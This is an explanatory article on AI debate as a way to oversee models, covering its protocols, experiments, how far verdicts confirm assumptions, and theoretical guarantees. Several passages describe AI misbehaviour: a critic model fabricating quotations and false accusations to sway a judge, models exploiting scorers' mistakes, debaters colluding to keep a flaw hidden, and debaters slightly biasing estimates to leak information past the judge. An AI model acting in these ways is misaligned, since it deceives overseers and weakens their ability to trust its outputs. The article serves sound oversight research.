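# What AI debate can and cannot verify about a model's assumptions

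## How AI debate works and what it is meant to check

AI debate is a way to check an AI model's work when its supervisor cannot do so alone. Two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge decides which model is right, and that model earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

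All reasoning relies on assumptions, which are propositions it takes as given. A cost estimate for a bridge may assume that steel prices will stay flat, perhaps without mentioning it. That assumption may be false, though it may still be close enough for a rough budget. A model can also state an assumption that it didn't use to reach its answer. Debaters who want to win have a reason to attack the other side's weakest assumption, so debate seems well suited to exposing bad ones. It is less clear how much one can infer about any particular assumption from the judge's verdict.

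### The oversight problem

People can supervise some tasks by demonstrating them, and others, such as a robot's backflip, by watching the result and judging it. Irving and colleagues addressed harder tasks, where the supervisor cannot tell a good result from a bad one even after seeing it, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to notice. Researchers call this general problem scalable oversight.

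In mathematics, for example, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems in one day in October 2026. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The rest needed human readers to check them. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Such corrections are normal in research mathematics, but few people are qualified to find the errors, and the number of proofs is growing fast. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who helped assess models' proofs for the First Proof project, says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models make mistakes no human who knew the vocabulary would make. Fluent use of technical terms is therefore poor evidence that the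 steps in a proof are valid.

The program Lean can check mathematical proofs, but no program can certify a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, an example Michael (2024) gives in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A reader who does not understand the science cannot give the model useful feedback on such a report.

### One debate, step by step

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Both debaters see the question, then Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would probably side with Bob. The debaters then take turns making short statements. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which challenges the unstated assumption that the traveller could get to Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues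 until it reaches a length limit or one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge then names a winner.

The payoff makes this a contest. In the original design the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, used a close variant. A judge model voted eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. If Alice got six votes, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. These payoffs add up to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same. With a human judge, stated confidence can replace the vote share. For example, a judge who is 75% sure of Alice's answer gives her a small reward and Bob a small penalty.

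Alice may not change her answer halfway. If she drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was then a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate also follows a single line of argument, so Alice and Bob discuss passports and never get to beaches, prices or the weather in February. The hope is that two strong opponents will focus on the deciding point, so that one short exchange can replace the whole tree of arguments they might have had. The 2018 paper supports this hope with an analogy from complexity theory and the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

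### What people use debates for

Some researchers run debates to help a judge reach their own answer to a question. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, people without relevant expertise read a debate about a scientific or technological development and then chose which of two statements about it was true.

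Debate can also produce reward labels, the scores a model learns from during training. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the model so that outputs like those that scored well become more likely. The scores usually come from people or another model, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Adding an opponent who points out those mistakes might prevent this. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems this way, with a weaker model as judge. After training, the model can answer users without a debate. Debate used this way therefore shapes how the model tends to answer, without necessarily checking the particular answer a user receives.

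A third use is auditing a finished piece of reasoning, which comes closest to checking an assumption. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a certain lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that it follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge understands almost none of these words, so the debaters have to keep breaking the disagreement into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can assess. This dispute is about a step in the reasoning. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge instead ruled on whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw the private chain of thought the model wrote before its visible solution.

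### Assigned sides, or a proposer and a critic

In the 2018 design, both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments have instead assigned the sides. Carro and colleagues gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the true statement and another copy the false one, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers required each debater to keep a consistent position, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up agreeing with each other in different words. In such an experiment, the *honest debater* is the one defending the true answer and the *dishonest debater* is the one defending the false answer, whatever either model believes.

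After the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), an audience member objected to forcing a model to argue for a falsehood, pointing out that scientists get at the truth through peer review, where authors defend what they believe. Bowman replied that nobody should assume a model will pick the side the evidence best supports. Because the motives of these systems are somewhat alien, a criminal trial is the better comparison.

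The alternative is to give the debaters different jobs. A *proposer* produces an answer and a *critic* examines it. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and both models could win or both could lose. Kenton and colleagues kept a strict contest, in which one side wins and the other loses. In one version they told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that mattered, and in another to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The proposer-critic form seems the better fit for testing assumptions, because the critic can concentrate on the step that fails instead of defending a rival answer.

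### What researchers compare debate with

A judge who does well after a debate might have done just as well without it, so experiments need a comparison. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced one called *consultancy*. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions, but nobody argues the other side. The consultant was allowed twice as much text per round as a debater, so that judges in both conditions had the same amount to read. Consultancy is a deliberately pessimistic model of ordinary training on human feedback, where raters who cannot tell true from false end up rewarding whatever sounds true. It also resembles everyday use, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation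 as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

Consultancy may be too easy for debate to beat, though. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledged in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that an expert who must defend a falsehood half the time will very often mislead a trusting judge. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *open* consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it actually produced. A reported advantage over this version is stronger evidence for debate.

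A simpler comparison is *direct answering*, in which the judge sees the question and the possible answers but gets no help from a debater. If debate does not beat direct answering, the arguments have not helped the judge. Carro and colleagues tested this differently, by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

### Information gaps and capability gaps

Debate can be tested only if the debaters have some advantage over the judge. In 2018 few models were better than people at anything one could debate, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information instead of relying on better reasoning. The debaters had a source that the judge could not see, which created an *information gap*. Michael and colleagues created one with science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software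 certified as genuine. Each could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story. Without such limits, the debaters would eventually quote the whole story, and the judge could read it and ignore the arguments.

With a *capability gap*, the judge and the debaters see the same material, but the debaters reason about it better than the judge does. Elasky and colleagues showed the judge both the programming problem and the proposed solution, so nothing relevant was hidden. The judge's difficulty was working out whether the solution was right.

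If an argument about a story assumes that the captain knew of the mutiny, one certified quotation might settle whether he did. A judge checking a proof that assumes some function is continuous may be unable to tell whether it is, even with every relevant line on the screen. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in the story experiments weakens once the judge can see the text, and take this to suggest that some of the gain came from fetching evidence rather than from better checking. Judges overseeing very capable models will both lack information and have trouble evaluating the information they have, but success at closing the first gap is weak evidence about the second.

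### How researchers test debate itself

The experimenters choose questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from the judge, and count how often the verdict is right. The hidden answer is the *ground truth*. In the story experiments, Michael and colleagues ranked judges by a score that rewarded honest reporting of confidence:

score = log₂(probability the judge gave to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds requested)

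A judge who asked for two extra rounds and finished 90% sure of the right answer scored about −0.25, while one who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1. The small penalty for extra rounds kept judges from prolonging the debate when they expected to learn little more.

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but researchers can only measure how well it works on questions with known answers. No experiment can entirely remove this mismatch. Kenton and colleagues had correct answers to all their mathematics problems, but deliberately kept them out of debate training and used them only to measure how well it went. This imitates the real situation about as well as anyone can, but applying the result to policy reports or research plans requires further argument.

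### Discussion among models is something else

Much published work on "multi-agent debate" studies a different procedure, with no judge and no model assigned to defeat another. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and usually choose the final answer by majority vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the effects of discussion and voting separately, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, one model alone averaged 72.1%, a vote without discussion reached 76.9%, and the best version with discussion reached 73.8%. They concluded that voting accounts for most of the gains that others had credited to debate. This finding is useful for understanding how to pool answers, but it provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can learn from two opponents.

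### The first experiment

Irving and colleagues tested judged debate on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, because the language models of 2018 could not argue well enough. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six, and the winner was the debater whose digit the judge then rated as more likely. A search program, not a trained model, chose each debater's moves. It had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, which brought play close to the best possible.

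The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images after a six-pixel debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was hard for the honest debater because the search tried all nine false digits for each image, and the liar won if any of them worked.

Those results depended on a rule that the liar name a digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The rule serves the same purpose as the ban on switching from Alaska to Hawaii, because a liar who can change the story as the evidence comes in is much harder to catch.

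A debater could choose pixels misleadingly but could not invent one, whereas in a debate in words either side can assert things that are untrue. Irving and colleagues stated that debate needs some evidence nobody can fake, and that two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. The limits on what the debaters could show probably mattered too. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the pen stroke, so an honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

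## What a debate verdict says about an assumption

Suppose a hospital asks a model how many beds a new ward needs. On an average day, 16 patients will need a bed, and the hospital can accept running short on at most 3% of days. The model recommends 24 beds, and its explanation includes the assumption that patients arrive independently. An auditor may want to know whether that assumption is true, whether it is good enough for the hospital's purpose, or whether the model used it to arrive at 24. These questions can have different answers, and a debate verdict usually settles at most one of them.

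### True, useful or actually used

If patients arrive independently, the number who need a bed on any day follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unrelated events. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the variance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4. Twenty-four beds is two standard deviations above the mean. Demand exceeds 24 on 2.2% of days, or about eight days a year. Since 23 beds would fall short on 3.7% of days, 24 is the smallest number that meets the target.

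But patients often arrive in clusters, as in a flu outbreak or after a coach crash. Suppose clustering leaves the average at 16 but doubles the variance to 32. Under a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows, demand exceeds 24 on 7.7% of days, or about 28 days a year. The hospital would need 28 beds to meet its target.

The assumption of independence is then false, but how much that matters depends on what the hospital is estimating. A finance officer estimates the average daily cost of care by multiplying 16 patients by the cost per patient. Clustering doesn't change that figure if patients cost about the same on busy days as on quiet ones. But someone who assumes independence when planning for surges would expect eight bad days a year and get 28.

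Statisticians who advise on drug trials face the same choice. *Assumptions, Modeling and Risks* (2026) notes that critics can easily challenge a modelling assumption for introducing bias, but that the assumption may still be useful in a specific context. An auditor therefore needs a stated purpose and a tolerance for error, such as the hospital's 3% of days, to judge whether an assumption is useful.

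Alternatively, the model may have found last year's plan among its documents, copied the figure of 24, and written the Poisson calculation afterwards to justify it. In that case the assumption had no part in producing the answer. Refuting the assumption would not explain why the model gave 24, and correcting it might not change what the model recommends for the next ward.

### The wording of the question decides what the judge decides

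The debaters could argue about any of the following questions. The answers on the right suppose that arrivals do cluster.

| Question for the debate | What it tests | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do patients arrive independently? | Truth of the assumption | No |
| Can we assume independence when estimating average cost? | Usefulness for budgeting | Yes |
| Can we assume independence when planning for surges? | Usefulness for surge planning | No |
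| Will 24 beds fall short on at most 3% of days? | The conclusion | No |
| Did the model get 24 by assuming independence? | Where the answer came from | The written argument cannot show this |

A vague question such as "Is 24 a good recommendation?" lets each side choose the interpretation that suits it. The critic can show that arrivals cluster, and the proposer can reply that the budget is unaffected. Both are right, so the verdict depends on how the judge interprets the question.

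A verdict on the conclusion is hard to trace to any one assumption. If the hospital could tolerate shortages on 10% of days, 24 beds would be enough even with clustering. The honest debater would then defend 24, and might well win with an argument that assumes independence. If the debater defending 24 loses, that doesn't show the independence assumption is false either, because 24 beds could also be too few if average demand turned out to be 18.

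The wording of a question can also keep a model from noticing an assumption. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a 2026 study of the small language model Minerva-7B, found that the model could correct a falsehood when asked about it but tended to accept the same falsehood when a question presupposed it. The model answered wrongly on 18 of the 25 prompts that presupposed something false, compared with 29 of all 125 prompts in the main test. Larger models may do better. Still, it would be unwise to ask debaters how many beds the ward needs "given independent arrivals" if independence is in doubt.

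Even a correct verdict covers only the claim that the judge assessed. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater arguing that arrivals are not independent could mention only flu outbreaks, all of them real. The judge would correctly conclude that arrivals cluster, but might also believe that flu explains most of the clustering, which nobody had examined. A judge may also get the debated statement right but keep a mistaken broader belief about the topic, a kind of judge error that Carro and colleagues tested for.

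### Why the argument cannot show where the answer came from

Two models could submit identical pages of reasoning even if one arrived at 24 by doing the Poisson calculation and the other copied 24 from last year's plan and then wrote the calculation. Debaters who see only the page have the same evidence in both cases, so the judge has no basis for different verdicts.

Debaters can sometimes show that the stated reasoning doesn't fully explain the model's answer. If the written calculation gives 21, something else must have led the model to 24. Finding the same number in last year's plan would also raise the suspicion that the model took it from there. But the absence of such clues proves little, since a model can start from an answer and write a calculation that reaches it.

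Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either, because its reply is more text of the same kind. A better test is to run the model again with an average demand of 20. The Poisson calculation would then give 29 beds, so a model that still recommended 24 would probably not be relying on it. Debaters could argue about the result, but the evidence would come from the test, as it would with other methods for identifying the reasoning a model actually used.

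### How far a verdict should change one's mind

For questions that debate can address, Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Say that an assumption *survives challenge* if an opponent attacks it and the judge still accepts it. Then

odds after the debate = odds before × P(survives challenge | true) ÷ P(survives challenge | false)

The odds of an assumption are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3. If true assumptions survive debate 90% of the time and false ones 30% of the time, survival multiplies the odds by 3. An auditor who thought independence had a 50% chance of being true should then raise that to 75%. One who started at 10% should go up only to 25%, and should still think the assumption is probably false.

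The ratio matters more than how often true assumptions survive. Suppose debaters get better with practice at defending false assumptions, so that 80% of them now survive. True assumptions still survive 90% of the time, but the ratio has dropped to 1.125, so survival is now very weak evidence that an assumption is true.

| True assumptions that survive | False assumptions that survive | 50% becomes | 10% becomes |
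|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 11% |
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 18% |

The last row covers the opposite problem, where practice makes attackers better at discrediting true assumptions. This is a realistic worry. In training runs that Kenton and colleagues describe, a critic routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge.

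An assumption's failure under challenge is also evidence about whether it is true. If 90% of true assumptions and 30% of false ones survive, then 10% of true ones and 70% of false ones fail, so a failure should lower a 50% belief in the assumption to 12.5%. In this example, the auditor learns more from a failure than from a survival. If 80% of false assumptions survive instead, a failure lowers the same belief only to 33%.

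Rates of 90% and 30% are close to those in one experiment. Figures from Elasky and colleagues imply that, for their strongest pair of models on programming problems, the judge accepted about 95% of correct solutions and 33% of incorrect ones after a debate, a ratio of 2.9. The proposer was right on about 74% of the problems, so the judge's acceptance raised the chance that a solution was correct to about 89%.

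But those rates apply to whole programs, and a judge can accept a program without considering a given assumption in it. To use the formula on the hospital's plan, an auditor would need survival rates from debates about comparable planning assumptions already known to be true or false. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate might reveal a causal assumption hidden in a scientific proposal, but they did not test this.

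If the same two models debate the same question again, the second verdict adds much less than multiplying the ratios would suggest, because the models will probably miss any weakness they both missed the first time. If the two debates were independent, surviving both at a ratio of 3 would raise a 50% belief to 90%.

### Assumptions that nobody contests

The formula applies only if somebody attacks the assumption. When nobody does, the auditor needs to know how often opponents leave true and false assumptions unchallenged. If they ignore 80% of true ones and 60% of false ones, their silence raises the auditor's belief that the assumption is true from 50% to only 57%. If the opponent cannot recognise this kind of error, its silence provides no evidence about the assumption.

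Sometimes both sides rely on the same assumption. Suppose Alice and Bob both use the Poisson calculation, but Alice defends 24 beds while Bob defends 23, arguing that shortages on 3.7% of days are close enough to the target. Bob could point out that arrivals cluster, but Alice would reply that 23 beds would then fall short on 10% of days, which is worse than her 7.7%. Bob is therefore better off saying nothing. In a strict contest, an attack helps only if it hurts the opponent more than the attacker, and an attack on a shared assumption often doesn't.

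Both answers in this debate are also wrong, because with clustering the hospital needs 28 beds. The judge may correctly find that Alice's argument is stronger and still approve a plan that misses the target. Experiments that assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one never put the judge in this position, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often it happens or how much harm it does. Letting the judge answer "neither" would help if either debater had a reason to show that both answers were wrong.

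A similar problem affects methods that send the judge to the point in dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models reduce their disagreement to a crux, which a weak judge can check without evaluating the entire output. But a premise that both models accept will never become the crux.

A critic with no rival answer to protect has less reason to stay silent, but it may still miss the problem. Elasky and colleagues report that their critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers and relatively rarely by inventing objections. On a set of abstract visual puzzles, the judges erred mostly by adopting the proposer's way of looking at the puzzle. Similarly, if everyone accepts that bed planning means choosing a point on a Poisson curve, they can check the arithmetic carefully without ever asking about clusters.

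Debaters are especially likely to share blind spots when they are two copies of one model, as they were in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Even when told to defend different answers, the copies have the same training and probably many of the same misconceptions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact expression for the damage in a simpler setting, where two models separately judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

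p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are unrelated, both models accept only 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, five times as many. In the worst case, the less accurate model accepts every false claim that the more accurate one does, so both accept 5%.

Debaters might also see the flaw and agree not to mention it. In a strict contest, a debater who holds back gives up a chance to win, so models would collude only if another goal outweighed that reward. They give up less in designs that let both models win. The transcript would look the same as if neither model had noticed the flaw, and current monitors are not good at detecting collusion in advance. In the simulated committees of *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), model judges detected collusion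 almost perfectly after the vote but scored only 0.67 before it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Bringing hidden assumptions into the debate

Using a critic from another model family is only a limited remedy for common blind spots. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. Pairing across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Reducing correlation has a limited effect because, under the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. A critic from another family may therefore be a worse choice than a more accurate one from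 the same family.

The problem extends to numerical guesses, such as the hospital's average demand of 16. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The models tended to be wrong about the same items in the same direction. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than across them.

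A small experiment on finding errors in documents and code had more encouraging results. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside reviewer's skill rather than from its being a different model. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors. Song also cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

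Anyone using several critics should collect their objections before the critics talk to each other. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), discussion among three models increased the share of questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that, in discussions about whether programs were correct, every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round. Neither study had debaters competing before a judge, but a panel of critics could lose useful disagreements in the same way.

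A simple check can also detect some shared errors without outside knowledge of the answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite on separate occasions. A model that accepts both "arrivals are independent" and "arrivals are not independent" must be wrong about one of them, and if two models both do this, they share an error. The check misses models that are consistently wrong, because two models that accept independence and reject its opposite pass whether or not arrivals are independent.

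Cross-examination lets one debater question the other and insist on an answer, so it can bring out an unstated assumption more directly. The critic might ask how the proposer got from an average of 16 to a shortage on 2.2% of days, and the proposer would have to mention independence or refuse to explain. This works only if the critic thinks to ask and recognises what is wrong with the reply.

Precise answers can also leave room for bias. Holland and colleagues analysed a formal version of debate with cross-examination, in which a debater estimates a probability at each step and the judge rejects a disputed estimate only if it is off by more than a set tolerance. A debater can therefore bias its estimates slightly without losing. These small biases can reveal information about something outside the question, and the amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proposed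 remedy is to look for discrepancies that persist across several rounds, which requires more work from the judge and reduces the debater's freedom to bias its estimates but does not eliminate it.

The auditor could instead ask for a list of every premise before the debate begins, since models seldom volunteer one. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined programs that models wrote to predict risk from the records of people who had received no treatment or other intervention. Such a prediction is sound only under certain assumptions, for instance that the untreated people resemble the treated ones once the program accounts for recorded differences. Among responses that took this approach, 2.4% of those from an initial set of models and 21.1% of those from a set of frontier models named at least one key assumption. On the healthcare task, the frontier models' rate was 11.3%. Claude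 Opus 5.5 named at least one in 29 of 30 responses on a child-welfare task, so the omission is not inevitable.

A list can also include premises that the conclusion does not use. This happened in 32.2% of the arguments that the system in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) rebuilt as explicit premises and conclusions. The system translated each argument into formal logic and used a program to delete any premise that appeared in no valid proof. This is a good way to stop debaters from wasting time on irrelevant premises, but it identifies what the conclusion logically depends on, not how the model reached it. Independence would stay on the hospital's list even if the model had copied 24 from last year's plan.

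Assumptions missing from the list are a harder problem. In *Elenchus*, Allen (2026) had a model question an expert about a 350-word technical specification. The expert started with ten commitments, and six of the model's seven challenges matched difficulties that the specification's designers had documented. But the expert was one of those designers and already knew about the difficulties, so the exercise did not test whether the method can uncover an assumption that nobody has noticed. Allen acknowledges that anything the model fails to raise may go unnoticed by both sides. A list for the hospital might include steady demand, an unchanged length of stay and enough nurses for every bed, but omit independence because neither model identified it as an assumption.

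## Why an honest debater should win: the argument and its premises

A list of premises helps an auditor only if a debater can show which of them is false. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A false conclusion needs at least one false support, so the honest debater needs to find only one part that fails in a case the liar has to defend in full. They acknowledged that whether this advantage is large enough in a particular setting is an empirical question.

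### Five premises

The argument depends on five premises, any of which can fail while the others hold.

1. The debaters can break the claim into parts that settle it. The shortage figure for 24 beds breaks down into a series of additions. A senior nurse's feeling that a ward would be unsafe may not break down at all, and then the judge has to accept or reject it whole.

2. The judge is right about the smallest parts. Being right about most of them is not enough, because the liar chooses where to put the false step. If the judge gets one kind of step wrong, a liar who knows which kind can use it every time.

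3. The honest debater can find the false part. Otherwise the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say why, and the judge sees a long argument that nobody has refuted. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

4. Both sides play well. One game of Go between professionals is good evidence about which opening move was better, while a game between beginners is hardly any. In the same way, a false assumption can survive because its critic was weak, and a true one can fail because its defender was.

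5. The debaters do not cooperate. If both would rather leave a flaw alone, the judge never hears about it and may trust the conclusion more because it seems to have survived a test.

Theorists have proved that the honest debater wins in several idealised versions of debate. These proofs are most useful for showing how strong their premises have to be.

### What a simple judge can decide

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that for a question n characters long, the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This limit rules out methods whose running time doubles with every extra character.

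On its own, the program can answer only questions in the class P, which are the ones it has time to work out. If one model proposes a solution and the program checks it, the range widens to NP, which includes puzzles that are slow to solve but quick to mark, such as very large sudokus. Adding an opponent widens it again. Alice now wins if she can make a statement x such that, whatever reply y Bob gives, the judge program H accepts her side of the question q:

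∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Longer debates add more of these symbols, giving ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves.

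The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows how to write any PSPACE problem as a formula of this kind with a fast H. The debaters take turns choosing values for the formula's variables. If the statement is true, the debater defending it can win whatever values the opponent chooses, and if it is false, the opponent can win in the same way.

A debate about counting primes shows how such a limited judge can catch a lie. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice says 169. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two numbers add up to 169. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, such as 589, which Alice has to claim is prime. The judge tests it and finds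 it is 19 × 31. With numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the range contains more than 10⁶⁰ numbers, but the debate takes only about 200 rounds.

But Bob must know the true count in every range they dispute. For a range that large, the best method cited in the 2018 paper takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but not that any model could compute it. Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

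Training may also fail to find good strategies that a model could compute. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. They hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth at every such equilibrium. But training might be unstable. Models could learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies they no longer encounter, and then lose when a dishonest strategy reappears.

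### Disputing the middle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win with limited computing power, even against a liar whose computing power is unlimited. The debates are "doubly efficient" because they limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

Alice and Bob disagree about a program that runs for a million steps and answers yes or no. Alice says the answer is yes, and Bob disputes it. Alice states what the program's memory contains after 500,000 steps, and Bob says whether she went wrong in the first half or the second. She then states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. Because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, only one step remains after about 20 rounds, and the judge checks it.

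In the hospital's Poisson calculation, the chance that at most 23 patients need a bed is the sum of 24 probabilities, one for each number of patients from 0 to 23. The total is 96.3%, so 23 beds fall short on 3.7% of days. Suppose a dishonest Alice claims the total is 97.1%. Shortages would then occur on only 2.9% of days, and 23 beds would meet the 3% target.

| Round | Range Alice adds up | Alice's total | True total | Part Bob disputes next |
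|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 11 patients | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12 to 23 patients |
| 2 | 0 to 17 | 66.7% | 65.9% | 12 to 17 |
| 3 | 0 to 14 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15 to 17 |
| 4 | 0 to 15 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 16 to 17 |
| 5 | 0 to 16 | 57.4% | 56.6% | exactly 16 |

Alice's last two figures imply that the chance of exactly 16 patients is 10.7%. The judge works it out on a calculator and gets 9.9%.

Alice could have moved the error by giving a different middle figure, but at least one half would still contain a mistake, because her starting point is right and her final total is wrong. The same is true each time they divide the disputed part. If instead Alice is honest and Bob is lying, he will end up objecting to a correct addition, whichever halves he disputes.

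The honest debater wins every time in this protocol, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and needs little computation to do so. Alice runs the million-step program once and keeps a record. Bob reruns the disputed parts, which takes about two million steps in total.

The guarantee assumes that both debaters can carry out the procedure and that the judge can recognise a correct step. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the procedure, so the debate about 23 beds cannot test whether the Poisson calculation was the right one to use.

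The judge also has to read about 20 descriptions of the program's memory, which could be very long if the program handles thousands of patient records. In a second version, Alice writes out every step in advance and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. Alice cannot make a bad step look correct by changing an earlier one, because she has already committed to every step.

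### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge needs to see. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the fewest bits (0s or 1s) a judge can read and still be sure of the right verdict under the best possible protocol. The judge can read bits from both the question and the transcript, and the transcript can be any length.

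Suppose answering the question takes a circuit of a million logic gates, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of a gate she got wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits and Alice's values for that gate's output and two inputs. In general, the judge needs at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits, or 23 in this case.

The main theorem extends this to every problem that efficient debates can decide. If n is the length of the question, the problems that need only on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint of polynomial length for each question length. In the proof that so few bits are enough, Alice and Bob first hold a full debate. Alice then writes out the calculation that the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob points to any mistake in it.

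The judge cannot do much better than this. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, has fewer than 2ᵏ positions it could ever read, counting every way the earlier bits could turn out. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all million positions, so k must be at least 20. Letting the judge choose bits at random could reduce k by about three at most.

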